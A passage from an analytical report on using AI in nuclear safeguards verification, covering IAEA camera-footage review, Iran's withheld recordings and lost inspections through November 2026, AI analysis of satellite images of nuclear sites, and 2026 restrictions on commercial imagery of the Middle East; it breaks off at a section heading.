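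Misses are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. With ten anomalous images and 99 percent sensitivity, the chance of missing at least one is about 10 percent, if the misses are independent. Checking a random sample of the images the model did not flag would hardly help. An inspector who looked at 3,000 of them and found nothing could conclude only that fewer than about one in a thousand was anomalous, which in this example could still mean almost 1,000 images. Inspectors could test the model better by staging suspicious movements in front of the cameras and seeing whether it flags them.

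The assumed 99 percent sensitivity is also generous for deliberate diversion, the case that matters most. Developers measure sensitivity on ordinary cask movements, which operators have no reason to hide. A state that wanted to remove fuel would try to make the removal look like maintenance, or would use a container absent from the model's training data. There is very little footage of real diversions to label, so opening the archive to everyone would not solve this problem.

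Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, names accuracy and false alarms as problems in reviewing camera footage and in checking used fuel with radiation measurements. Physicists can simulate what a detector should record from the fuel and train a model on the results. Simulating everything that might happen in a reactor hall is harder, although researchers have made synthetic images of nuclear containers, such as those in Sandia's Limbo dataset.

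### What the agency says it lacks

The agency's plans for AI now go well beyond cameras. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces two initiatives. SGAi is meant to find uses for AI across safeguards and set rules for it. SGLake would bring together data from many separate systems on one secure platform.

SGLake suggests that some of the agency's trouble with data is internal. The agency already holds the accounts, sensor readings and reports, but a model cannot easily combine them while they are in different systems. The 2025 workshop likewise advised the agency to integrate its information and improve its quality so that AI could make full use of it. Combining the data will make the need-to-know rule harder to apply, because a person or model with access to the whole platform could see far more than any one task requires. The agency therefore wants role-based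 access controls.

Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), at the American government laboratory Oak Ridge, put more weight on training data. In *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, they point out that models need large, unbiased datasets, which are hard to produce for safeguards. Labelling takes expert knowledge and a lot of time. They write mainly about open sources and satellite images, where secrecy is much less of an obstacle, so their argument is good evidence that labels would still be scarce even if inspection footage were public. They also warn that AI makes it easier to plant false information in open sources.

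The workshop's experts noted that nobody can fully explain some models' decisions, and that the agency must therefore validate the results rigorously. In camera review, this is a smaller problem for the images a model flags, because the inspector can look at them. The problem is serious for the images the model passes, because they may be 99 percent of the total and perhaps nobody will ever look at them.

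Staff and money are short too. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new tools depends heavily on voluntary contributions from states. In January 2026 the IAEA listed 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support, including tools for advanced AI analysis and training to help staff understand AI. The workshop also named limits on computing, and recommended small models for well-defined tasks, partly because they need little computing power.

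The agency's legal duties restrict how a model may be used. According to the IAEA, AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A model may flag that a cask left the pool on a day with no declared transfer, but a person has to decide whether the state has broken its agreement. National privacy laws could also cause difficulty, because cameras in plants film the workers.

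### What an AI company can get

The American start-up Atomic Canyon illustrates how much access an outside developer can get. Its chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed a partnership in Vienna during an agency symposium on AI and nuclear energy. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company can use IAEA data to refine its models, and that the partnership aims to make the agency's unclassified information, including its publications, easier to use. The company had earlier built a search system trained on millions of pages from the American nuclear regulator.

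The partnership could be very useful to someone looking for a technical standard or a report on reactor design. It is not known to give the company access to camera footage, inspection reports or states' accounts, and under paragraph 5 the agency could not provide them on its own authority. A model trained on the agency's publications may learn how inspectors review footage, but it won't have been trained on any footage.

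People with the right skills can get closer to the data by working for the agency. Governments can lend it experts at their own expense, and Brookhaven and Sandia joined its early trials as partners. These routes are open mainly to people a government is willing to sponsor. Independent researchers have nothing comparable to the CTBTO's vDEC contract.

### Does secrecy slow the agency too?

Confidentiality is arguably a problem only for outsiders. The agency has the footage, its staff may use it, and they have trained models that inspectors now rely on. Most of the obstacles the agency lists would remain even if every state published its recordings, since it would still need labels, money, trained staff and careful validation. The four-year gap between the first published trial and the seven Canadian facilities doesn't prove that secrecy caused delay either. The IDC took about nine years to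 bring NET-VISA into its analysts' routine, although it had all the data from the start.

But secrecy makes work harder for inspectors and the developers of their tools. The Joint Research Centre writes that it had to build its tool in a very secure environment with severe restrictions on data, and that this created "unique challenges". Its developers first train each model quickly on limited data, then test it with inspectors over a long period. The IAEA cannot send confidential footage to a model that runs only on a company's servers, so it has to install and maintain everything on its own machines. It has done this with a chatbot for its safeguards staff, which uses an offline language model. The agency can therefore use current models, but it needs the hardware and the people to run them.

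Secrecy also limits the help the agency can get from outsiders. Outsiders could build NET-VISA for the IDC because they had access to IMS data, but nobody outside the inspectorates can do the same for camera review because there is no public set of real footage on which to compare methods. The agency has to find partners one at a time, and outsiders have to take the agency's and Euratom's word that the tools miss nothing important.

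The second view is therefore right, though the disadvantages to the agency look moderate. Thomas and colleagues found in 2021 that smaller training sets gave results nearly as good as the full set did, which suggests that more footage from the same cameras would not have helped much. Footage from other plants might help more. The agency could check this by training one detector on a single state's footage and another on the same amount from several consenting states, then testing both at a plant that neither was trained on. If the second detector did much better, the limits on pooling would be reducing accuracy as well as slowing the agency's work.

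## Iran's withheld camera recordings and lost inspections

Software that reviews camera footage cannot help inspectors who have no footage. In Iran, the IAEA has at times been unable to watch its cameras' recordings, gone months with no cameras running, and been unable to send inspectors into bombed plants. By November 2026, it could no longer say how much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium still existed or where it was.

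### Cameras without recordings, 2021 to 2022

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the agency since 1974. The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), added cameras in the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Under the deal, Iran also applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later, and in December 2020 its parliament passed a law to restrict inspections.

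According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran announced on 15 February 2021 that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures", including the Additional Protocol, on 23 February. On 21 February, Iran and the agency reached a temporary understanding that the agency's extra equipment would keep running for up to three months and the data would stay in Iran. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*, Iran's atomic energy organisation promised to hand over the memory cards if the United States lifted sanctions and said the footage would otherwise be "deleted forever". The understanding expired on 24 June after one extension, and Iran did not reply when the agency asked what would happen next.

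The cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings. *Iran to allow new memory cards in UN’s nuclear site cameras* (Karimi and Gambrell, 2021) reported that Iran agreed to new memory cards in September 2021 but continued to withhold the recordings. The IAEA (2022) told its Board that inspectors had set up cameras at a new workshop in Isfahan on 24 January 2022, but without the recordings they could not confirm whether Iran had started making centrifuge parts there.

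Some recordings from a workshop in Karaj disappeared. Iran removed four cameras from the site in June 2021 and said a drone attack had damaged them. When inspectors examined the remains in September, one camera's data storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran allowed replacements only in December, under an agreement that also let its security and judicial officials analyse a sample camera (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 15 December 2021). So for about six months, nobody outside Iran could tell whether the workshop was producing.

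On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that all the extra monitoring equipment had to be removed, including 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that this did not include about 40 other cameras covered by the basic safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency could tolerate an interruption of three to four weeks at most, after which it would need much stricter measures to check what Iran declared. The interruption lasted far longer. The agency installed cameras at centrifuge workshops in Isfahan in May 2023, but it still says it last verified centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021.

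### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Inspectors still had regular access to Iran's declared nuclear material until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the strikes ended two days later. The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and then withdrew its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, and Iran's refusal to cooperate prolonged the interruption that the bombing had caused.

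Inspectors regained some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists inspections at the Bushehr power plant from late August 2025. On 9 September, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board of Governors passed a resolution asking Iran for details of its uranium stock. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had still visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction, but they had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

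On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped a second time. The IAEA returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The only inspection since then was another visit to Bushehr, on 12–15 September.

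The agency's latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes the report as calling the missing information "a matter of proliferation concern". The article also says that Bushehr is the only facility inspected since June 2025, but inspectors also visited undamaged sites the following autumn and winter. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

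### Iran's reasons and the agency's answer

Iran's reasons for withholding the recordings have changed. In 2021 and 2022 it treated them as something to trade, and its envoy said it would release them only if the 2015 deal was fully restored, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*. Iran also argued that the extra cameras went beyond its safeguards agreement, and the agency did not dispute this.

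Since the strikes, Iran has mainly cited security. On 2 February 2026 it told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it told member states that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use it for more attacks (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

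Grossi replied on 3 February that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The agency holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It has offered to discuss how inspections of the damaged sites would work and to take Iran's security concerns into account. In November it suggested "technical and gradual measures".

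Iran's fear about how inspection data will be used is reasonable. The agency's confidentiality rules allow it to give the Board specific information. In its report of 27 February, which the Board made public five days later, the agency named the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. A gradual approach would not entirely solve this, because the agency wants a written report on the uranium before it inspects, and the Board has asked for the locations. Iran would therefore have to reveal the most sensitive fact, where the uranium is, at the start.

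But security concerns do not explain why Iran withheld recordings in 2021, when it was openly bargaining over sanctions. Secrecy is also not clearly safer for Iran, because in Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival that cannot monitor a state well enough to deter cheating may attack it instead. The November dispute fits their trade-off between openness and security, but it would look much the same if Iran had moved uranium and wanted to hide it.

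### Which gaps later access could close

The recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 are the clearest example of limited access to monitoring data. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed to store them so that the agency could later reconstruct what had happened, but Iran has not handed them over. If it did, the IAEA could still estimate how many centrifuge parts the monitored workshops made in that period.

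Some of these recordings may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors sealed the first cameras they removed, with their data, in storage at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the strikes of June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. If the data were still at those sites and were destroyed, inspectors can no longer get access to them.

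The six months without cameras at Karaj are an observation limit, and so is most of the period after June 2022 for centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment). The agency says it will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge for any of these. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they could not tell from that count how many others Iran built and put somewhere else. Records might help, but the agency warned in 2022 that even if they were complete and accurate, "considerable challenges would remain" (quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, 2022).

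The bombed plants are harder to classify. Nobody has measured the uranium there since the strikes, so strictly speaking there are no data to withhold, and this too is an observation limit. But Iran could lift it by admitting inspectors, because uranium can still be there years later, whereas unfilmed work in a workshop can't be observed afterward. Inspectors could then establish what is in the plants now, though not who has entered or left since June 2025.

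### The uranium enriched to 60 percent

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Power plants typically use uranium enriched to a few percent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90 percent. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

On 17 May 2025 the agency put Iran's stock of this material at 408.6 kilograms. Its estimate for 13 June, the day the strikes began, is 440.9 kilograms, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The other 8 kilograms are an estimate based mainly on how the plants had been running. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock amounts to

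440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6

bombs, which agrees with Grossi's warning of as many as ten if Iran enriched it further. By the same calculation the unverified 8 kilograms represent about a fifth of a bomb. The old books were in good order.

Continuity of knowledge allowed the agency to carry such a figure forward. If inspectors have weighed a container, sealed it and kept a camera on it, they do not have to weigh it again next month to know what it holds. Once they cannot check the seal or the camera, they know only what the container held in the past. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months. It can no longer give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. Some of it may be under rubble or in the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran may have moved or further enriched some of it.

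On the day of the first strikes, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. The agency has received no account of where the material went.

To rebuild a baseline, the agency first wants Iran to submit a special report on its enriched uranium, along with updated design information for the damaged plants. The two sides would then agree on how inspectors could work there. Inspectors would compare the buildings with the design information to help work out where material could be and how someone could remove it. They would then count and weigh the containers, measure the enrichment, take samples, and install new seals and cameras, and continuity of knowledge would start again from that day.

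The result would then have to match the old figure. Suppose inspectors find 400 kilograms and Iran says the strikes destroyed 35. That leaves

440.9 − 400 − 35 = 5.9

kilograms unaccounted for, which sounds small. But the 35 kilograms rest on Iran's word unless inspectors can recover and measure the remains, and they would contain 21 kilograms of uranium-235, not far short of a bomb's worth. Uranium in a crushed container may have leaked and reacted with moisture in the air, which would make it much harder to measure than uranium in an intact one.

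Finding all 440.9 kilograms in intact containers would restore most of the knowledge the agency has lost about this stock. It would not rule out a second, undeclared stock, because the agency has also lost track of the ore concentrate and centrifuges Iran could have used to make one. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material unless Iran applies the Additional Protocol.

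### What AI could add without inspectors

AI would be most useful if Iran released the old recordings. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) called reviewing about 1.5 years of footage an enormous task. If 27 cameras had each taken a picture every five minutes from 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022, they would have produced about 3.7 million pictures. Reviewing each picture for five seconds would take about 5,100 hours. Software that could safely dismiss 99 percent of them would cut this to about 51 hours. The agency would have to train the software to recognise centrifuge parts instead of fuel casks, but the recordings could supply the examples.

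Procurement records could help estimate how many centrifuges Iran built without monitoring. Some designs use carbon-fibre rotors. If, hypothetically, Iran bought 10 tonnes of carbon fibre and each rotor takes 2 kilograms, it could have made at most 5,000 rotors from those purchases. A language model could search customs data, invoices and company registers for the purchases and compare them with any production records Iran supplied. The estimate would be too low if Iran had smuggled in more fibre or made its own. A model can flag records that contradict each other, but a state that falsifies its records will try to make them consistent.

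Publications can reveal plans that a state has not formally declared. In 2023 the agency learned from the website of Iran's atomic energy organisation that Iran had chosen sites for new reactors, for which it had not supplied early design information. A model could monitor thousands of such pages and scientific papers in Persian and flag changes quickly. This would reveal less about secret work, because the people doing it have reason not to publish.

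Satellite images have been the agency's main view of the bombed sites. In early February 2026 its analysts saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked for an inspection. Iran refused. A model could count the vehicles, compare the pattern with earlier months and alert an analyst sooner, but it would need companies to keep supplying images. They largely stopped doing so for Iran later in 2026. Even with images, the agency wrote that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity it saw at Natanz and Fordow without access. A truck might carry uranium, equipment or soil. Even a small truck could hold the uranium, because all 440.9 kilograms would take up only about 130 litres as solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound Iran keeps it in, although safe storage would mean dividing it among many containers.

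Outsiders can also do nearly all of this work using open sources. The agency's remaining advantage at the bombed sites is its older inspection records, which would help a model identify unusual purchases or construction. Governments may have spies and better satellites, though the offer of a $20 million reward suggests that American intelligence also has gaps.

None of these sources can measure uranium inside a closed container. Inspectors do that by weighing the container and holding a detector against its wall to pick up the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. A few metres of rock absorb almost all of those rays, and satellite photographs do not record them. Full and empty cylinders look identical from outside, so even a better model could not tell them apart using these sources. Someone has to put an instrument next to a cylinder in the Isfahan tunnels to know what it holds.

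## What AI can read from satellite images of nuclear sites

A satellite can photograph a nuclear plant without the owner's consent, so its images are most valuable where inspectors cannot go. Karen Steinmaus, who then headed a section of IAEA analysts, made this point in the IAEA Bulletin (2016). Software is already good at narrow tasks, such as finding a familiar type of site or estimating when construction began. It is much worse at working out what happens under a roof, mostly because the image doesn't contain that information.

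### What decides what an image shows

The resolution of an image is the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. A 12-metre truck is 40 pixels long at a resolution of 30 centimetres, 4 pixels long at 3 metres, and about one pixel long at 10 metres. An analyst could recognise the truck at 30 centimetres, would see only that something was there at 3 metres, and would probably miss it at 10 metres. Ikonos, launched in September 1999, was the first commercial satellite with a resolution finer than one metre.

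The revisit rate matters most for short events. Suppose workers take six hours to load a truck, and a satellite gets a clear picture of the site every five days. The chance that a picture falls within those six hours is

6 / (5 × 24) = 5 percent

With a clear picture every day, it rises to 25 percent. Many satellites also pass at the same time of day on predictable orbits, so a careful site operator can work between passes. Even a satellite that rarely revisits a site will record a new road, because the road stays in place.

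Ordinary optical cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images are grainy and take training to read. Thermal sensors measure the heat that the ground and buildings give off, but their pixels are much coarser, typically 70 to 100 metres across on public satellites.

Parada and colleagues write that analysts can use the vapour rising from a plant's cooling towers, and the hot water it discharges into a river or the sea, to estimate how much nuclear material it uses or produces. Assembling a bomb leaves no comparable sign. It can take place in a small laboratory, as Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, and a satellite would photograph only the roof.

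### Finding a site nobody has declared

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of wide-area search by neural network, using missile sites instead of nuclear plants. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, they searched about 94,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The missile sites usually have four to six launch pads in a ring around a control post, a pattern that stands out from above. They trained the network on fewer than 100 Chinese sites in images with one-metre pixels, cut the study area into about 19.6 million overlapping tiles, and ran the network on each tile.

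The network flagged about 9,300 tiles, which the software grouped into about 2,100 candidate locations. Four people with no experience of satellite images then checked the candidates in 42 minutes on average, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. People with an average of 700 hours' experience with such images took about 57 hours, 81 times as long, to search the same land by eye. Both groups scored about 90 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

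The area contained 16 missile sites, of which 14 were already known and the unaided searchers discovered two, so fewer than one candidate in 100 was real. The network was useful because it reduced the land people had to examine to about 1/660 of the total.

At the same rate, a search of Iran, which is about 17 times as large, would produce some 37,000 candidates. People could check them in about 12 hours, at 1.2 seconds each. The main obstacle would be recognising an undeclared enrichment plant, which has no ring of launch pads and might look like a warehouse or a tunnel entrance. Neither a network nor a person looking for 1.2 seconds could tell it from a real warehouse. Even when a country declares a plant, images may not be enough to find it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency had commercial images of Isfahan but still could not locate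 the enrichment plant Iran had declared there.

### Detecting change at a known site

Monitoring a known site is easier, because the analyst can compare new images with earlier ones. In *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data*, Moore, Chu and Zhu (2025) tried monitoring Natanz, where Iran has been building an underground hall for assembling centrifuges since 2020. High-resolution images were too infrequent to date the work exactly, so they used 335 free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. These images had 10-metre pixels and gave a clear view about every five days from December 2019 to July 2024.

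A new building takes up only a few pixels, so comparing whole images can easily miss it. One method divides the image into blocks of several sizes. For each date and block, it measures whether the earlier images resemble one another more than they resemble the later ones, then combines the results. In a simulation where only 10 of 1,000 measurements changed, the method detected the change in all 100 trials, while an older method without blocks detected it in 21.

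Moore and colleagues list the eight strongest changes their method detected at Natanz. Seven matched construction visible in high-resolution images, including a dirt road, the foundation of what was probably a concrete plant, and a new access highway. The eighth, from April 2024, may have been a small building, but the evidence was inconclusive. Another method also found all seven confirmed changes. The main advantage of Moore and colleagues' method at Natanz was that it showed where in the image each change had occurred.

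The seven matches are weaker evidence than they appear. Before looking for changes, Moore and colleagues marked by hand where construction existed in five high-resolution images, then fitted a small model for each pixel to those marks. Three of the eight detected dates fall within the 16 days before one of those images. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the marks probably influenced the dates. The strongest change, dated 24 January 2022, came a day before one of the images. The recording of Sentinel-2 data also changed that month, though the researchers tried to correct for this. The construction was real, but the method may date it less precisely than the results suggest. A test at a site without hand-marked images would show how well it works.

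The method also needs the complete series of images, so it cannot yet send alerts as new images arrive. Comparing images can reveal only surface changes, a limit that also applied to the CSIS study of Lop Nur.

### Is the plant running?

Large reactors are the easiest case. One that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity gives off about 2,000 megawatts of waste heat. If it heats 50 cubic metres of river water a second, the water warms by

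2 × 10⁹ / (50,000 × 4,200) ≈ 9.5 °C

where 50,000 is the flow in kilograms per second and 4,200 is the energy in joules needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. A thermal satellite can detect that if the warm water spreads over several pixels. A centrifuge plant gives off far less heat, and rock or soil may cover it.

Allison and Herzog report that AI analysis of thermal images has shown early promise for nuclear plants in general. However, states disguise signs of nuclear activity, which makes it hard to rely on AI without a human analyst. For reactors on ships or barges, *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025) identifies visible signs of each stage, from construction and fuel loading to operation and decommissioning, and rates how detectable they are in three types of commercial image. Those ratings would be a good starting point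 for an experiment.

A single image may reveal little about whether a missile site is in use. In the missile study, Marcum and colleagues put active and inactive sites in the same class because they often could not tell them apart. Crews move the launchers between sites or store them under cover, so an empty pad may belong to a working site.

Indirect signs can also mislead. In July 2021, analysts quoted by Defense One (2021) judged, partly from hardened roads and a new car park, that a new Iranian centrifuge assembly hall was mostly complete. They expected it to start operating in perhaps 18 months to two years. The hall was probably the one at Natanz, where Moore and colleagues found builders still adding a major access road in September 2023. Iran may have started using the hall before then, but the roads were a poor guide to when construction would finish.

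To test image-analysis software properly, researchers need to know when each plant was running. They can find this out for power reactors, whose output is usually public. For enrichment plants, the operator and the IAEA have the records, and the IAEA must keep its copies confidential. Outside researchers therefore have limited access to the records they need to label the images, even when they can buy the images themselves.

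### General-purpose models

Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, could spare analysts from training a new detector for every type of object. An analyst could ask the model, for example, whether anyone had cleared a tunnel entrance since May. But these models still make mistakes on pictures that ordinary people find easy.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) tests AI models' visual perception with 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, ranging from reading text to following moving objects. Its developers removed ambiguous questions and checked the answers, so that wrong answers would more likely reflect poor perception than a misunderstood task. They found consistent weaknesses.

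If a model overlooks three of five trucks in a satellite image, all its conclusions about traffic will be based on the wrong count. Giving the model close-ups or having a separate detector count the trucks might help. Inconsistent counts would be a particular problem for change detection, because a model that counts four trucks in an image on one try and five in the same image on the next will sometimes report a change that never happened.

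However, the benchmark covers the perception people rely on in everyday tasks, so it doesn't show how often models would fail on overhead images where objects appear tiny. Its results also don't apply to a network trained for one task, such as the missile-site detector.

Satellite images are also very large. An image of a square 10 kilometres on a side contains about 1.1 billion pixels at a resolution of 30 centimetres. If a model accepts pictures 1,000 pixels wide, someone has to cut the image into about 1,100 tiles or shrink it until a truck is one pixel long. If the model raised a false alarm on 1 percent of the tiles, an analyst would have about 11 false alarms to check per image.

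Famous sites make poor test cases for general models. Captioned pictures of Natanz are common online, so a model may recognise the place and repeat what people have written about it. A fair test would use images taken after the model's training ended, preferably of plants that have had little publicity.

### Too few plants to learn from

Even with unlimited images, a neural network would have few known enrichment or reprocessing plants to learn from, and those plants do not look alike. Iran has declared four enrichment plants. Fordow is inside a mountain, the main plant at Natanz is in buried halls, a smaller pilot plant is nearby, and the agency cannot locate the fourth, at Isfahan. A network trained on the first three might well miss the fourth. Parada and colleagues add that states could take many different routes to a weapon.

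The missile study suggests that variation among sites is as much of a problem as a shortage of examples. Marcum and colleagues' best network reached an accuracy of 98.2 percent on Chinese sites after training on fewer than 100 examples. The same type of network reached about 96.5 percent on a worldwide set of 2,209 sites, which varied far more in layout and construction. The two figures come from different test images, but they show that a small number of examples can be enough if the sites are similar. The researchers also rotated and mirrored each image to make 144 versions of it, which teaches a network to ignore orientation but cannot supply layouts missing from the originals.

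Another approach is to detect the parts of a site separately and combine the results, as Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) did for missile sites in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*. For a nuclear plant, the parts might include electrical substations, ventilation stacks and double fences, and there are plenty of pictures of these to train a model on. Chemical works and data centres have them too, so the method would probably raise more false alarms, but it would probably also miss fewer unusual plants.

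### Faked images and real roofs

Parada and colleagues warn that states could use AI to forge images, either to accuse a state of building something that does not exist or to hide something that does. Altering images is an old practice, and they cite a Swedish state agency that hid a government organisation's headquarters in aerial photographs by pasting trees and fields over the buildings.

One defence against altered images is to get them straight from the company that operates the satellite, with a digital signature like the one on IMS recordings. A signature would not have exposed the Swedish alteration, because the official source of the photographs had altered them itself. To catch that kind of fake, analysts need a second image from an independent source, ideally from a different type of sensor, such as radar if the first image is optical. A forger would then have to make the two images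 agree with each other and with pictures from the days before and after.

Parada and colleagues also suggest training AI to spot signs of manipulation. This could help catch crude fakes, but a forger with access to the detector can keep adjusting an image until it passes. I would put more trust in images from a second satellite, which would also help when a state dismisses a genuine photograph as a fake. But this check is weaker when few companies supply images, as has happened in the Middle East since the restrictions of 2026.

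A state can also hide things from satellites without forging anything. *Satellite images show new activity at Iran nuclear sites amid protest tensions* (UNB) reports that Iran has put new roofs over badly damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, and analysts think the roofs are meant to block the view from above. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports that Iran also buried three tunnel entrances at Isfahan. The images show that Iran covered something, but no software can use them to reveal what is underneath.

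### What the IAEA's analysts are short of

The IAEA acquired 556 commercial satellite images in 2017, 1,951 in 2019 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. The 2023 total is fewer than five a day for the whole world. Analysts compare the images with the site layouts that states have declared, look for undeclared construction or mining, check that closed plants stay closed, and prepare inspections. Outsiders can buy many of the same images but lack the states' confidential declarations to compare them with.

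By mid-2025 the IAEA's supply of satellite images had become more flexible. The agency reported that it could stream images online and choose the most relevant ones directly from a company's catalogue. It was also using radar satellites and satellites that frequently return to the same site.

The IAEA's published needs for satellite imagery are mostly for methods. Of the 17 priorities it published in January 2026, the only satellite item is the ability to use newer kinds of data, including radar, thermal and multispectral images, which record several bands of light. Better change detection in large volumes of data is on the longer list. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes machine learning for satellite change detection as one of the tools the agency is developing. The priorities cover only work that needs outside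 support, so they do not prove that the agency has all the images it wants.

Analysts are also short of time. The agency describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and Parada and colleagues describe a gap between the number of analysts and the rapidly growing amount of information. Software that could safely discard images without relevant changes would help. Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that the agency was shorter of methods and time than of images.

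Some questions would remain open even with more of all three. In March 2026 the IAEA used commercial satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. It could not determine from the images whether Iran was still enriching uranium.

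## The 2026 restrictions on satellite images of the Middle East

In March 2026 Planet Labs and Vantor, the two main American sellers of satellite images, began to delay or withhold images of Iran and its neighbours. Outside analysts kept studying the same nuclear sites with the same software, so the following months came close to an experiment on the effect of access to images.

Planet's pictures were a bigger loss than Vantor's because Planet photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, more often than any competitor. It has more than 200 satellites, and its daily images have pixels about 3 metres wide. Vantor takes much sharper pictures, but fewer of them, and mostly of places that customers request.

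### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

On 6 March, a week into the war, Planet told customers that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours. Customers normally received such images almost immediately, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). In a notice dated 9 March, quoted in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and widened it to cover all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and "existing conflict zones".

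On 4 April Planet made the hold indefinite. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that the company did so at the US government's request, backdated the hold to 9 March and expected it to last until the war ended. Planet would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Under the 14-day rule, customers should already have had access to images taken up to 21 March, so the backdating seems to have withdrawn nearly two weeks of images from sale.

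The trade publication SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions after almost four months. Later accounts suggest that it lifted only some of them. On 28 August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described the restrictions as a problem for reporting on Iran and Gaza. On 6 October, the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks.

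The reopening was still incomplete in November. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a New York Times opinion piece of 11 November by the image analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. They found that Planet had restored part of its Middle East coverage. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) listed Gaza and southern Lebanon among the affected areas.

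The blank areas also extended well beyond the war zone. MigNews (2026), relaying an earlier New York Times investigation, names Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan.

### Who still got the pictures

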